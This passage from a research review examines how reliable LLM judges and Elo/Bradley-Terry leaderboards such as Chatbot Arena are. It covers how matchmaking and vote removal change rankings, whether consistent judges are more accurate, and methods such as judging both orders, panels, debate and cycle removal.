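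Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo, like a reward model, recovers the true order under strong stochastic transitivity if sampling is equal, but they warn that it can fail under other matchmaking. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) showed that Elo can misorder the players in simple transitive games. They describe real games as "transitive, not additive", meaning that players can have a clear order even though the log-odds of one beating another don't add up along a chain.

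### Changing the baseline changes the ranking

Some leaderboards that use model judges compare every system with a single baseline, which is an extreme form of unequal matchmaking. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks systems by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only four of the chatbots (20%) had the same rank in all 20. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

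The Elo gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o depends on which model is the baseline. The two were even when compared directly, so they tie with GPT-4o as the baseline. They should therefore beat Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but GPT-4o's rate was 0.68 and GPT-4-Turbo's was 0.72. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo leads by about 33 Elo points.

This example turns a tie into a lead but doesn't reverse a ranking. A reversal requires one chatbot to do better than another against one baseline and worse against a second, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. A reversal doesn't require a cycle, and these 20 chatbots had none when the judge saw both orders.

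The rankings may be more stable than the 20% and 61% figures suggest. When two neighbours swap places, two positions change, so the roughly eight positions on which a typical pair of rankings disagree could come from just four such swaps. Noise also contributes, because with 805 instructions each win rate is uncertain by up to about 3.5 percentage points either way. A different set of instructions might have removed the difference between 0.68 and 0.72.

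A very weak or very strong baseline makes the noise worse. A 100-point Elo lead raises the win rate from 50% to 64% against an evenly matched baseline, but only from 95% to 97% against a very weak one. The 20 baselines included Vicuna-13B, which most of the other chatbots beat easily, so some rankings would have differed even if the judge's preferences had followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

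### Round-robin and Swiss-style tournaments

Xu and colleagues recommend running a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of chatbots on every instruction, and then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They measured how closely the resulting ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking of the same 20 chatbots. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

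| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the opposite order to Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 of 190 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 of 190 |
| Fixed baseline, length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 of 190 |
| Round robin, length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 of 190 |

The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With length control, the tournament corrected a net four pairs, a small gain measured on a single set of 20 chatbots. With the fixed baseline, length control corrected 18 pairs, so the judge's bias towards long answers mattered much more than the choice of opponents.

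The tournament's main drawback is the number of comparisons it needs. To reduce that number, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds chatbots to the ranking one at a time. SWIM first compares each new chatbot with a random opponent. It then refits the scores and picks the opponent with the closest score that the new chatbot hasn't met yet, repeating this until the number of opponents reaches about the base-2 logarithm of the number of chatbots already ranked.

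| Design | Pairings to rank 20 systems | Pairings to add a 21st | Pairings to rank 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 19 | 1 | 99 |
| SWIM | 65 | 5 | 567 |
| Round robin | 190 | 20 | 4,950 |

Each pair of chatbots is compared on all 805 instructions, with four calls to the judge per instruction. A round robin of 20 chatbots therefore takes about 612,000 calls, and SWIM takes about 209,000. SWIM agreed with Arena almost exactly as well as the round robin did, but Xu and colleagues tested SWIM only without length control, so the correlations of 96.4% and 86.3% apply only to the round robin.

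A round robin makes the ranking more stable because every system faces the same opponents equally often. It needs no baseline, and with 20 systems, an odd result between two of them affects only one of each of those two systems' 19 win rates. As with reward models, the fitted ratings then rank systems by Borda score. This gives a single ranking but doesn't remove any cycles in the preferences, and the ranking still depends on which systems are included.

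SWIM brings back some dependence on matchmaking, because each system's opponents depend on the order in which systems join and on a random first match. If the win rates don't fit Bradley-Terry, two runs could rank the same systems differently. The published test averages the correlation with Arena over 2,000 random trials, which can hide large changes in one system's rank.

### How badly do real votes fit the model?

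Real votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but more flexible models have barely improved predictions of Arena votes. Tang and colleagues tested eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, and rejected Bradley-Terry for all of them, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena. In a dataset that large, even a very small departure can be statistically significant, so they also compared how well different methods predict the next result. The table gives each method's average loss. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693.

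| Method | Arena | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Several numbers per player, which allows cycles | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| A separate win rate for every pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

In the card game Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck, Elo improved on guessing by less than half as much as the best method did, which suggests that particular match-ups matter a lot. On Arena, Elo predicted slightly better than both methods that allow cycles.

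Tang and colleagues attribute results like this to sparse data. A method's total loss is the error that would remain even with its best settings plus the extra error from having to learn those settings, which is small for simple models. Arena has over 23,000 votes per chatbot but only about 181 per pair. The result could therefore mean either that Arena votes contain little cyclic structure or that there were too few votes to learn it.

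*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) finds in 1.8 million Arena votes that when two models are closely related, the stronger one wins more often than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. This is equivalent to an Elo gap of 105 points instead of 73. With that many votes, chance alone would move the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

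They model this by multiplying the score gap by a factor k that depends on how two models are related:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (r_A - r_B)

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimate is 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. Near-copies also tie more often, and the estimates fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when ties count as half a win for each side, as they do on Arena.

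A positive k can make a preference stronger or weaker but never reverse it, so this departure can't produce a cycle. It does make ratings depend on matchmaking, because the estimated gap between two related models grows when they are paired more often. Correcting for it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than those that don't, even with this larger dataset, which makes it more likely that Arena votes contain little cyclic structure.

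Pairwise preferences can also identify a clear best model without giving a consistent ranking of the rest. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an early Arena dataset, although the preferences as a whole did not form a single ordering.

### How a few votes can change the leader

Even without cycles, a ranking can be fragile because removing a few votes can change the leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of votes that have this effect. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. The refit confirms that the leader changes, though a smaller set might also be enough.

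| Ranking | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite original order.) Such upsets have the most influence because a vote's effect on the fit grows with the difference between the result and the prediction. Losing a comparison that a model had a 95% chance of winning counts nearly twice as much as losing an even one.

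Even so, two votes can reverse only a tiny gap. For a model with 5,000 votes at typical win rates, removing two such losses raises its score by about 0.3 Elo points, while the sampling error is about 11 points either way. The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore effectively tied. Confidence intervals show such a tie better than ranks do, although Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on intervals can also change. In some arenas, removing a small share of votes was enough to end a model's sole lead.

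Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. A simpler explanation is that it has only six models. Each appears in a third of the comparisons on average, compared with 4.4% on a leaderboard with 45 models, so a larger share of all votes must change to close the same gap. MT-Bench's leading models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may also have been further apart.

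### Close scores and cycles need different tests

Testing a ranking by removing votes detects close scores, but it can miss a cycle. Suppose judges compare each pair in the example with A, B and C 1,000 times. Someone would have to remove about 100 of the 3,000 votes, or 3.3%, before B caught up with A. The ranking is more robust than MT-Bench's by this test, yet A loses its lead if judges compare A and C twice as often as the other pairs.

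If two systems are 1 Elo point apart and the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a handful of votes may reverse their ranking, but how systems are paired for comparison doesn't affect their true scores.

More votes help only when scores are close, by shrinking the sampling error until the order is clear or the difference is too small to matter. In a cycle, more votes only make it clearer that the order depends on how often each pair is matched. Leaderboard operators can test for this by refitting the same votes with different weights on the pairs. If the scores change by more than sampling error can explain, the win rates don't fit the rating model. The NBA result supports treating close scores and cycles as separate problems, since 17 of nearly 110,000 games were enough to change the leader in a sport with objective results.

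### How Arena computes its ratings in 2026

Arena, the main public leaderboard, still uses a weighted Bradley-Terry fit with added terms that control for style, according to its *FAQ*. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of selection, but new and leading models can appear more often.

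According to the policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. This addresses the problem that Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan describe. If A and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs, giving each vote on that pair a tenth of the weight restores the order A, B, C.

However, "unbiased" here can only mean that the scores match those from a chosen pattern of comparisons, such as equal sampling. When votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, another pattern would give different scores. Weighting also can't supply results for pairs of models that were never compared. Arena retires older models, so a new model may be linked to them only through chains of other opponents, and the estimated gap between their scores then depends on the chain.

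The mix of prompts can also shift the scores. Since May 2026, Arena has counted the votes it collects partway through ordinary chats. These chats involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena said scores might move slightly as it added the votes.

To account for close scores, Arena now shows a *rank spread* next to each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank adds the number of other models whose intervals overlap the model's own. In LMArena's published example of ten models from its July 2025 data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies above all the others, so its spread is only rank 1. An earlier preview of the same model is second by score, but its interval overlaps four others, so its spread among the ten is 2 to 6.

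These intervals don't show how much the ranks depend on matchmaking, but an isolated misfit should have little effect. On a leaderboard of about 50 models with equal weights, a misfit in one pair as large as the 33-point one between the two Llama models would move either model's score by less than a point. The second and tenth models in that example are 37 points apart. The order would change noticeably only if many pairs departed from the rating model's predictions in the same direction, or if the systems were already almost tied.

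## Do more consistent judges give more accurate results?

Judges that rarely reverse themselves usually pick the right answer more often, at least when the judges differ widely in ability, but a perfectly consistent judge can still prefer the wrong answers. Consistency is a less certain guide to how well a judge will rank a large set of answers, because most reversals happen on close pairs, where mistakes affect the ranking less.

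### Evidence that consistent judges are more accurate

Feng and colleagues compared the SAGE scores of their 13 judges with the judges' error rates on two labelled benchmarks. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one answer follows the instructions and the other only looks better, the rank correlation with error rates was 0.80 for pair instability and 0.79 for order violation. On 599 questions with labels from RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. Order violation mostly counts the same position flips as pair instability, so the two correlations on each benchmark are largely the same result.

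In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured flip rates and Cohen's kappa (chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels) for 17 judges. Judges with lower flip rates tended to have higher kappa. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the paper's published figures, is -0.89 on JudgeBench, where each pair has one objectively correct answer, and -0.83 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences.

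Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Suppose a judge has to pick a winner and only one answer is correct. If the verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. With f the flip rate and a the accuracy on pairs that don't flip,

accuracy over both orders = a × (1 - f) + f/2

A judge that flips on 40% of pairs can be at most 80% accurate, while one that never flips can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

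Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs. With the answers in their original order, the judges agreed with the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. A footnote explains that accuracy on pairs that flip always averages 50% across the two orders, so the lower range doesn't show that swapping the answers makes a judge worse. The higher range is more informative, because it means that 31% to 40% of the verdicts that survived a swap were wrong. If a judge is right on 65% of the pairs that don't flip, cutting its flip rate from 50% to 30% would raise its overall accuracy only from 57.5% to 60.5%.

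Feng and colleagues also argue that order violation sets a lower limit on the number of mistakes. Correct verdicts would all fit one ranking, so the number of wrong verdicts must be at least the smallest number that would have to change to make them all fit. On SAGE's hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's order violation of 4.08 out of 30 means that at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. The argument is valid, but it sets no upper limit on the number of mistakes.

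### The argument that errors on close pairs are cheap

Brocai and Becker reply that consistency measures give too much weight to pairs that hardly affect the ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by the score gap. A verdict for the weaker answer is therefore little evidence of a mistake when the gap is 0.2 and the stronger answer should win 55% of the time, but strong evidence when the gap is 3 and the stronger answer should win 95% of the time. Flip rates and agreement rates count the two cases equally.

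Reversing any verdict moves one win from one answer to the other, which doesn't explain why errors do more harm when the two answers are far apart in the ranking. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs average out, while errors on far pairs tend to push an answer's score in one direction. An answer in the middle of the ranking has close competitors above and below it, so undeserved losses to slightly worse answers offset undeserved wins over slightly better ones. But the answers far from a top answer are all below it, so errors on those pairs can only lower its score.

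Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation. Every simulated judge agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in where their disagreements fell. The rankings became much less accurate as the disagreements moved from close pairs to far pairs.

However, 60% agreement is low. Norman and colleagues' judges matched human preferences on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding those that people had called ties. Brocai and Becker report that when agreement is higher, the simulated judges all come close to the correct ranking and the placement of errors matters less.

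They also compared the consistency of six real judges with how closely each judge's ranking matched the human one, using the school reading passages and student essays. The p-values are adjusted for multiple tests.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts unchanged after a swap, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Verdicts unchanged after a swap, close pairs | 0.25 | 0.89 |
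| Verdicts unchanged after a swap, far pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Inconsistent triples | -0.61 | 0.17 |

Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on the passages, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept 78% of its verdicts and did hardly better, at 0.69, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 80% and reached 0.83.

The experiment is good evidence that consistency on far pairs matters, but it doesn't show that overall consistency is a poor guide. It has only 12 data points, from the same six judges on two sets of educational texts, so its correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.86. The corresponding range for Feng and colleagues' 0.80 is roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the two results may not conflict. The experiment's correlation is also higher for the essays (about 0.83) than for the passages (about 0.37).

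Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could miss moderate effects. They argue that a measure too weak to reach significance with 12 data points is too noisy for choosing a judge. But significance depends on the number of judges as well as the strength of the relationship, and a true correlation of 0.56 would still be useful to a developer with no human labels.

### Why the two sides get different results

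The studies measure different kinds of accuracy. Feng et al. and Norman et al. score each pair separately, so a flip always counts as half a mistake. Brocai and Becker score a ranking of 200 texts, in which many errors cancel out.

The datasets also differ in their mix of close and far pairs. Every JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so a judge can choose wrongly even when the two answers look alike. In Brocai and Becker's essays, 28% of pairs had the same human grade, and a flip on one of these isn't clearly a mistake.

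The correlation also depends on the range of judges compared. Norman and colleagues' judges flipped on 2% to 38% of JudgeBench pairs. Among the 11 judges with flip rates between 10% and 23%, the correlation between flip rate and kappa weakens from -0.89 to about -0.65. A very high flip rate is a good reason to reject a judge, but a small difference between two fairly consistent judges is a much weaker reason to prefer one.

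Gupta and Kumar found a similar pattern with cycles when four judges ranked eight summarisation systems by coherence. Mistral-Small-3.1 had the most cycles and the worst ranking, with 13 of the 28 pairs of systems in the opposite order to the human ranking. Llama-3.1-70B had the fewest cycles but got six pairs wrong, compared with four for GPT-4o-mini and five for Qwen-2.5-72B. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles corrected one pair for Llama, added one error for GPT-4o-mini and made no difference for the other two.

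Han and Kim (2026) tested newer judges and got a mixed result. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, they had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in both orders, then compared each judge's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from the human votes.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Pairs of systems in the opposite order to human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 6 of 36 |
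| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 6 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 79% | 15 of 36 |

The least consistent judge again has the worst ranking, but the two most consistent judges do worse than the two in the middle. With only nine systems, a difference of four pairs could be due to chance. Han and Kim also point out that Haiku and Flash-Lite may share the voters' tastes more, which doesn't make their verdicts more correct.

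### When close pairs decide the result

Brocai and Becker agree that close pairs will matter more on leaderboards of leading systems with similar performance. Their argument relies on errors cancelling out, which happens least at the top of the ranking. The best system has no better rivals, so it can't gain undeserved wins, and errors against its close competitors can only lower its score.

Two systems with similar average scores can still give very different answers to the same question, especially a hard one that only one of them gets right. Brocai and Becker suggest that this is why benchmarks built from difficult prompts separate models well. A leaderboard of closely matched systems can therefore include many pairs of answers that are far apart in quality.

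That is less likely when all the answers come from one model, as they often do in reinforcement learning. On SAGE's hard set, which imitates this situation, even the most consistent judge gave contradictory judgements on a quarter of pairs.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a similar task, choosing the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama models wrote all the answers, and GPT-5 scored each one separately out of 100. Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but most of the variation was between prompts, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made over random choice.

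Tied scores caused much of this loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of close pairs alone. When GPT-5 compared answers directly, its accuracy was 66.3% on pairs with small gaps and 94.1% on pairs with large gaps. A judge's average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many large-gap pairs the test contains, and it can be much higher than the judge's accuracy on the pairs it will judge in training.

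Systematic errors on close pairs are a particular problem in training. Brocai and Becker say that a judge that is right on far pairs but uses length to decide close ones is much better than a judge with the opposite pattern. This is true for ranking a varied set of texts. But if nearly all the pairs are close, the judge will decide most of them by length, and training on its verdicts would teach the model to write longer answers.

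### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly transitive and, leaving aside answers of equal length, would pass every consistency test in SAGE. The same is true of any judge that ranks answers by a fixed score, even if the score is unrelated to quality.

A judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent, but it can do worse than chance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, so this judge would be right only about 40% of the time.

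Chen and colleagues distinguish *invariance*, keeping a verdict when an edit shouldn't matter, from *sensitivity*, changing it when the edit changes the correct verdict. They prove that a judge can have any combination of the two, so high invariance doesn't guarantee any sensitivity. They asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and had people decide which edits should change the verdict. The models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

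Judges also often repeat the same mistake when they compare two answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a judge as robust on a pair only if it is right in both orders, because a consistently wrong judge is no more useful than an inconsistent one. The table breaks down their seven judges' verdicts on 139 difficult pairs, each with a subtle error in one answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

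| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flipped | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 11% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 24% | 37% |

Judges with fewer flips were generally more accurate here too. But between two thirds and four fifths of each judge's wrong verdicts came from pairs it got wrong in both orders, and swapping the answers can't detect those mistakes. GPT-4o flipped less often than Llama-3.3-70B but was less accurate, because it got more pairs wrong in both orders.

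Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is an even weaker test of its accuracy. On JudgeBench, the rank correlation between Norman and colleagues' measure of repeatability and kappa is only about 0.37. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges, but it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the responses were swapped and had the second-lowest kappa. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama-3-8B gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, yet its scores agreed less well with human ratings. For mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama-3-8B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

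A change that makes a judge more accurate can make it less consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of asking a judge to rank a list of answers. Asking for the whole ranking directly produced the highest accuracy but also the most position bias.

Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge's preferences. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner among human voters. Samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the voters' choice reliably on 22 pairs. Opus 5.5, the judge least affected by answer order, didn't reliably identify the voters' choice on eight pairs, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts). On those pairs, it either preferred the other system or split its verdicts too close to 50-50 to settle the question.

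## What makes a judge's verdicts more consistent?

Judging each pair in both orders is the best-supported way to make verdicts more consistent, because it cancels much of the position bias. Rubrics and panels of judges bring smaller gains, and debate between models usually makes verdicts less consistent. A drop in measured inconsistency can mislead, because any procedure that forces verdicts into a ranking removes cycles even if the ranking is wrong. A better test is whether the verdicts also agree more closely with people or with known correct answers.

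### Combining the two orders

Judging both orders doubles the number of calls, and the developer has to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict. The simplest rule is to record a tie, which can create tie violations. The developer can instead average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. In tests by Xu and colleagues, averaging reduced inconsistency by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

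The rule for turning a judge's preferences into verdicts matters less for a leaderboard, which averages over many prompts. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences among 20 chatbots. The resulting ranking ordered 30 of the 190 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena when they used the probabilities directly, 31 when they recorded averages near 50% as ties, and 32 when they always gave the win to the chatbot above 50%.

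TrustJudge, the method of Wang and colleagues, also uses probabilities, but it gives ties a separate probability. It adds each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

In the following example, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
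| Total | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The simple rule would record a tie. TrustJudge picks A, because the judge favours A more strongly in the first order than it favours B in the second. The next table compares the two rules on sets of five answers and on agreement with the researchers' reference verdicts.

| Judge | Sets with a violation, conflicts as ties | Sets with a violation, TrustJudge | Correct verdicts, conflicts as ties | Correct verdicts, TrustJudge |
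|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

Breaking ties with a coin toss might produce much of the same improvement as TrustJudge. If a judge chooses at random, recording its conflicts as ties makes 59% of triples inconsistent, and settling each conflict with a coin toss lowers this to 25%, a reduction of 58%. For a judge that follows Bradley-Terry with gaps of 2 points between neighbouring answers, the coin toss lowers the share of inconsistent triples from 8.2% to 2.8%, a reduction of 66%. In a separate test that counted triples, TrustJudge reduced violations by 55% to 70% across three judges.

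The accuracy gains have the same problem. Wang and colleagues count a tie as wrong whenever the reference verdict names a winner, so breaking those ties at random would make half of them correct. TrustJudge needs access to the judge's probabilities but no calls beyond judging each pair in both orders, and using those probabilities is more sensible than tossing a coin. But without a test against random tie-breaking, it's hard to say how much the probabilities add.

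Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the verdict from whichever order made the text more predictable to the model (lower perplexity). On sets of four answers, for three of four judges, this left more violations than adding probabilities did. This method also keeps any position bias in the order it selects.

A real gain in consistency may not come from better judgement. The order of the answers strongly affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, but its averaged preferences were rarely inconsistent when no tie band was applied. Xu and colleagues suspect that once averaging cancels the position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, keep the verdicts consistent.

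### Rubrics, reasoning and ties

Xu and colleagues tested six prompts on their most closely matched set of chatbots, with GPT-4-Turbo judging 805 instructions.

| Prompt | All three preferences unchanged after a swap | Inconsistent, with ties | Inconsistent, without the tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
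| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist made verdicts slightly more consistent on its own but less consistent when combined with reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which then clash with the checklist. Without the tie band, letting the judge declare ties nearly doubled the number of instructions with inconsistent verdicts, from 47 to 92. It also made the judge's preferences more sensitive to position.

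Feng and colleagues got better results from their fixed rubric, which reduced position flips by 16.1%. This doesn't show that the rubric reduced cycles or made the verdicts more accurate. A fixed rubric takes only one extra call per question, however many pairs the judge compares.

Reasoning also helped in SAGE. When Feng and colleagues asked judges for a verdict without an explanation, most became less consistent. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's results worsened by 52%, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved.

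This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, who also found fewer flips with reasoning. The increase they found was in inconsistent triples, which SAGE's measures largely miss. A developer who wants to reduce position bias has good grounds to ask the judge for reasoning, but should check separately for cycles.

Asking about one criterion at a time may not help either. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, 44.7% of sets of four answers contained a violation of transitivity, compared with 7.2% in their main test of overall quality. The two tests used different questions and answers, so the change of criterion may explain only part of the gap.

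### Panels and debates

Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three different models into a panel. The table shows how often verdicts conflicted after a swap.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best member of the strong panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, best member of the weak panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weak panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |
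| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.6% | 38.8% |

Each panel was slightly more consistent than its best member but needed about three times as many calls. Choosing a better judge can improve consistency more. On the hard set, the weak panel gave conflicting verdicts more often than Qwen3-4B, a small open model working alone.

Pooling judges with different tastes can also create cycles. After subtracting the minimum that flips require, order violation on the hard set fell from 0.33 to 0.22 for the strong panel but rose from 0.35 to 0.45 for the weak one. These differences are small, and the figures left after subtraction don't capture every cycle, so they only weakly suggest that a panel's makeup matters.

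Debate made verdicts less consistent in tests by Feng and colleagues. They used ChatEval, in which copies of one model take on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist, and argue before reaching a verdict. For Qwen3-4B, debate increased conflicting verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% of pairs on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. Results were still worse than without debate when the copies argued for one round instead of two, took different roles or spoke simultaneously.

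Debate appeared to reduce conflicts only for Qwen3-30B on the hard set, from 64.9% to 51.8%. But the same model had a conflict rate of only 41.3% in Feng and colleagues' main results, and compared with that figure, debate made it less consistent there too.

### Removing cycles after judging

A more direct approach is to delete or reverse verdicts until no cycle remains. The result always fits a ranking, but the original verdicts may not determine which one. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these verdicts removes the cycle, and each choice puts a different answer first.

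The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. It made almost no difference to how well Gupta and Kumar's judges ranked systems, and the gains Hu and colleagues found may come partly from their ranking rule. *Voting with the Graph* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by turning a graph of verdicts into a consensus reward.

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) discard whole sets of comparisons instead of single verdicts. They added four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, and a judge compared 20 models in all 190 pairs for every wording. This produced 76,000 comparisons, with one set per wording and 50 sets in each of eight categories. They kept the 25 sets per category with the fewest cycles of three or four models, then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to random draws of 20 of those sets.

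The table shows how far the resulting rankings were from Arena's human ranking, averaged over the categories. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones.

| Sets of comparisons used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| The 25 with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Those with the fewest cycles, at most two per question | 0.070 | 0.076 |

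The last row suggests that paraphrasing isn't the main source of the gain. Keeping the most consistent wordings of each question didn't improve the ranking for GPT-5, as it should have if certain wordings confused the judge. The ranking improved only when the filter could drop whole questions. Two of the eight categories, extraction and writing, account for nearly all of GPT-5's average improvement.

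A question produces fewer cycles when the answers differ clearly in quality, so the filter may mainly be selecting questions that are easy to judge. This can be useful for ranking models, but it doesn't make the judge more reliable on the questions the filter drops. Each category also has only ten questions, so the benefit might not carry over to a new set of questions.

Huang, Sun and Yang also prove that, in a simple model where every verdict is equally likely to be right, the true ranking can be recovered from about half as many sets of verdicts if none contains a cycle. But such sets can be extremely rare. By their formula, if a judge is right 90% of the time and compares 20 models, only about 1 set in 50 million has no cycles. They acknowledge this inefficiency and suggest allowing a few cycles.

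They also warn that a judge with a stable bias can produce consistent sets. This is a particular concern for GPT-5, which judged each pair in only one order. If the models always appear in the same sequence, position bias can remove cycles, and the filter would favour the sets where the bias was strongest.

### Changing the training data

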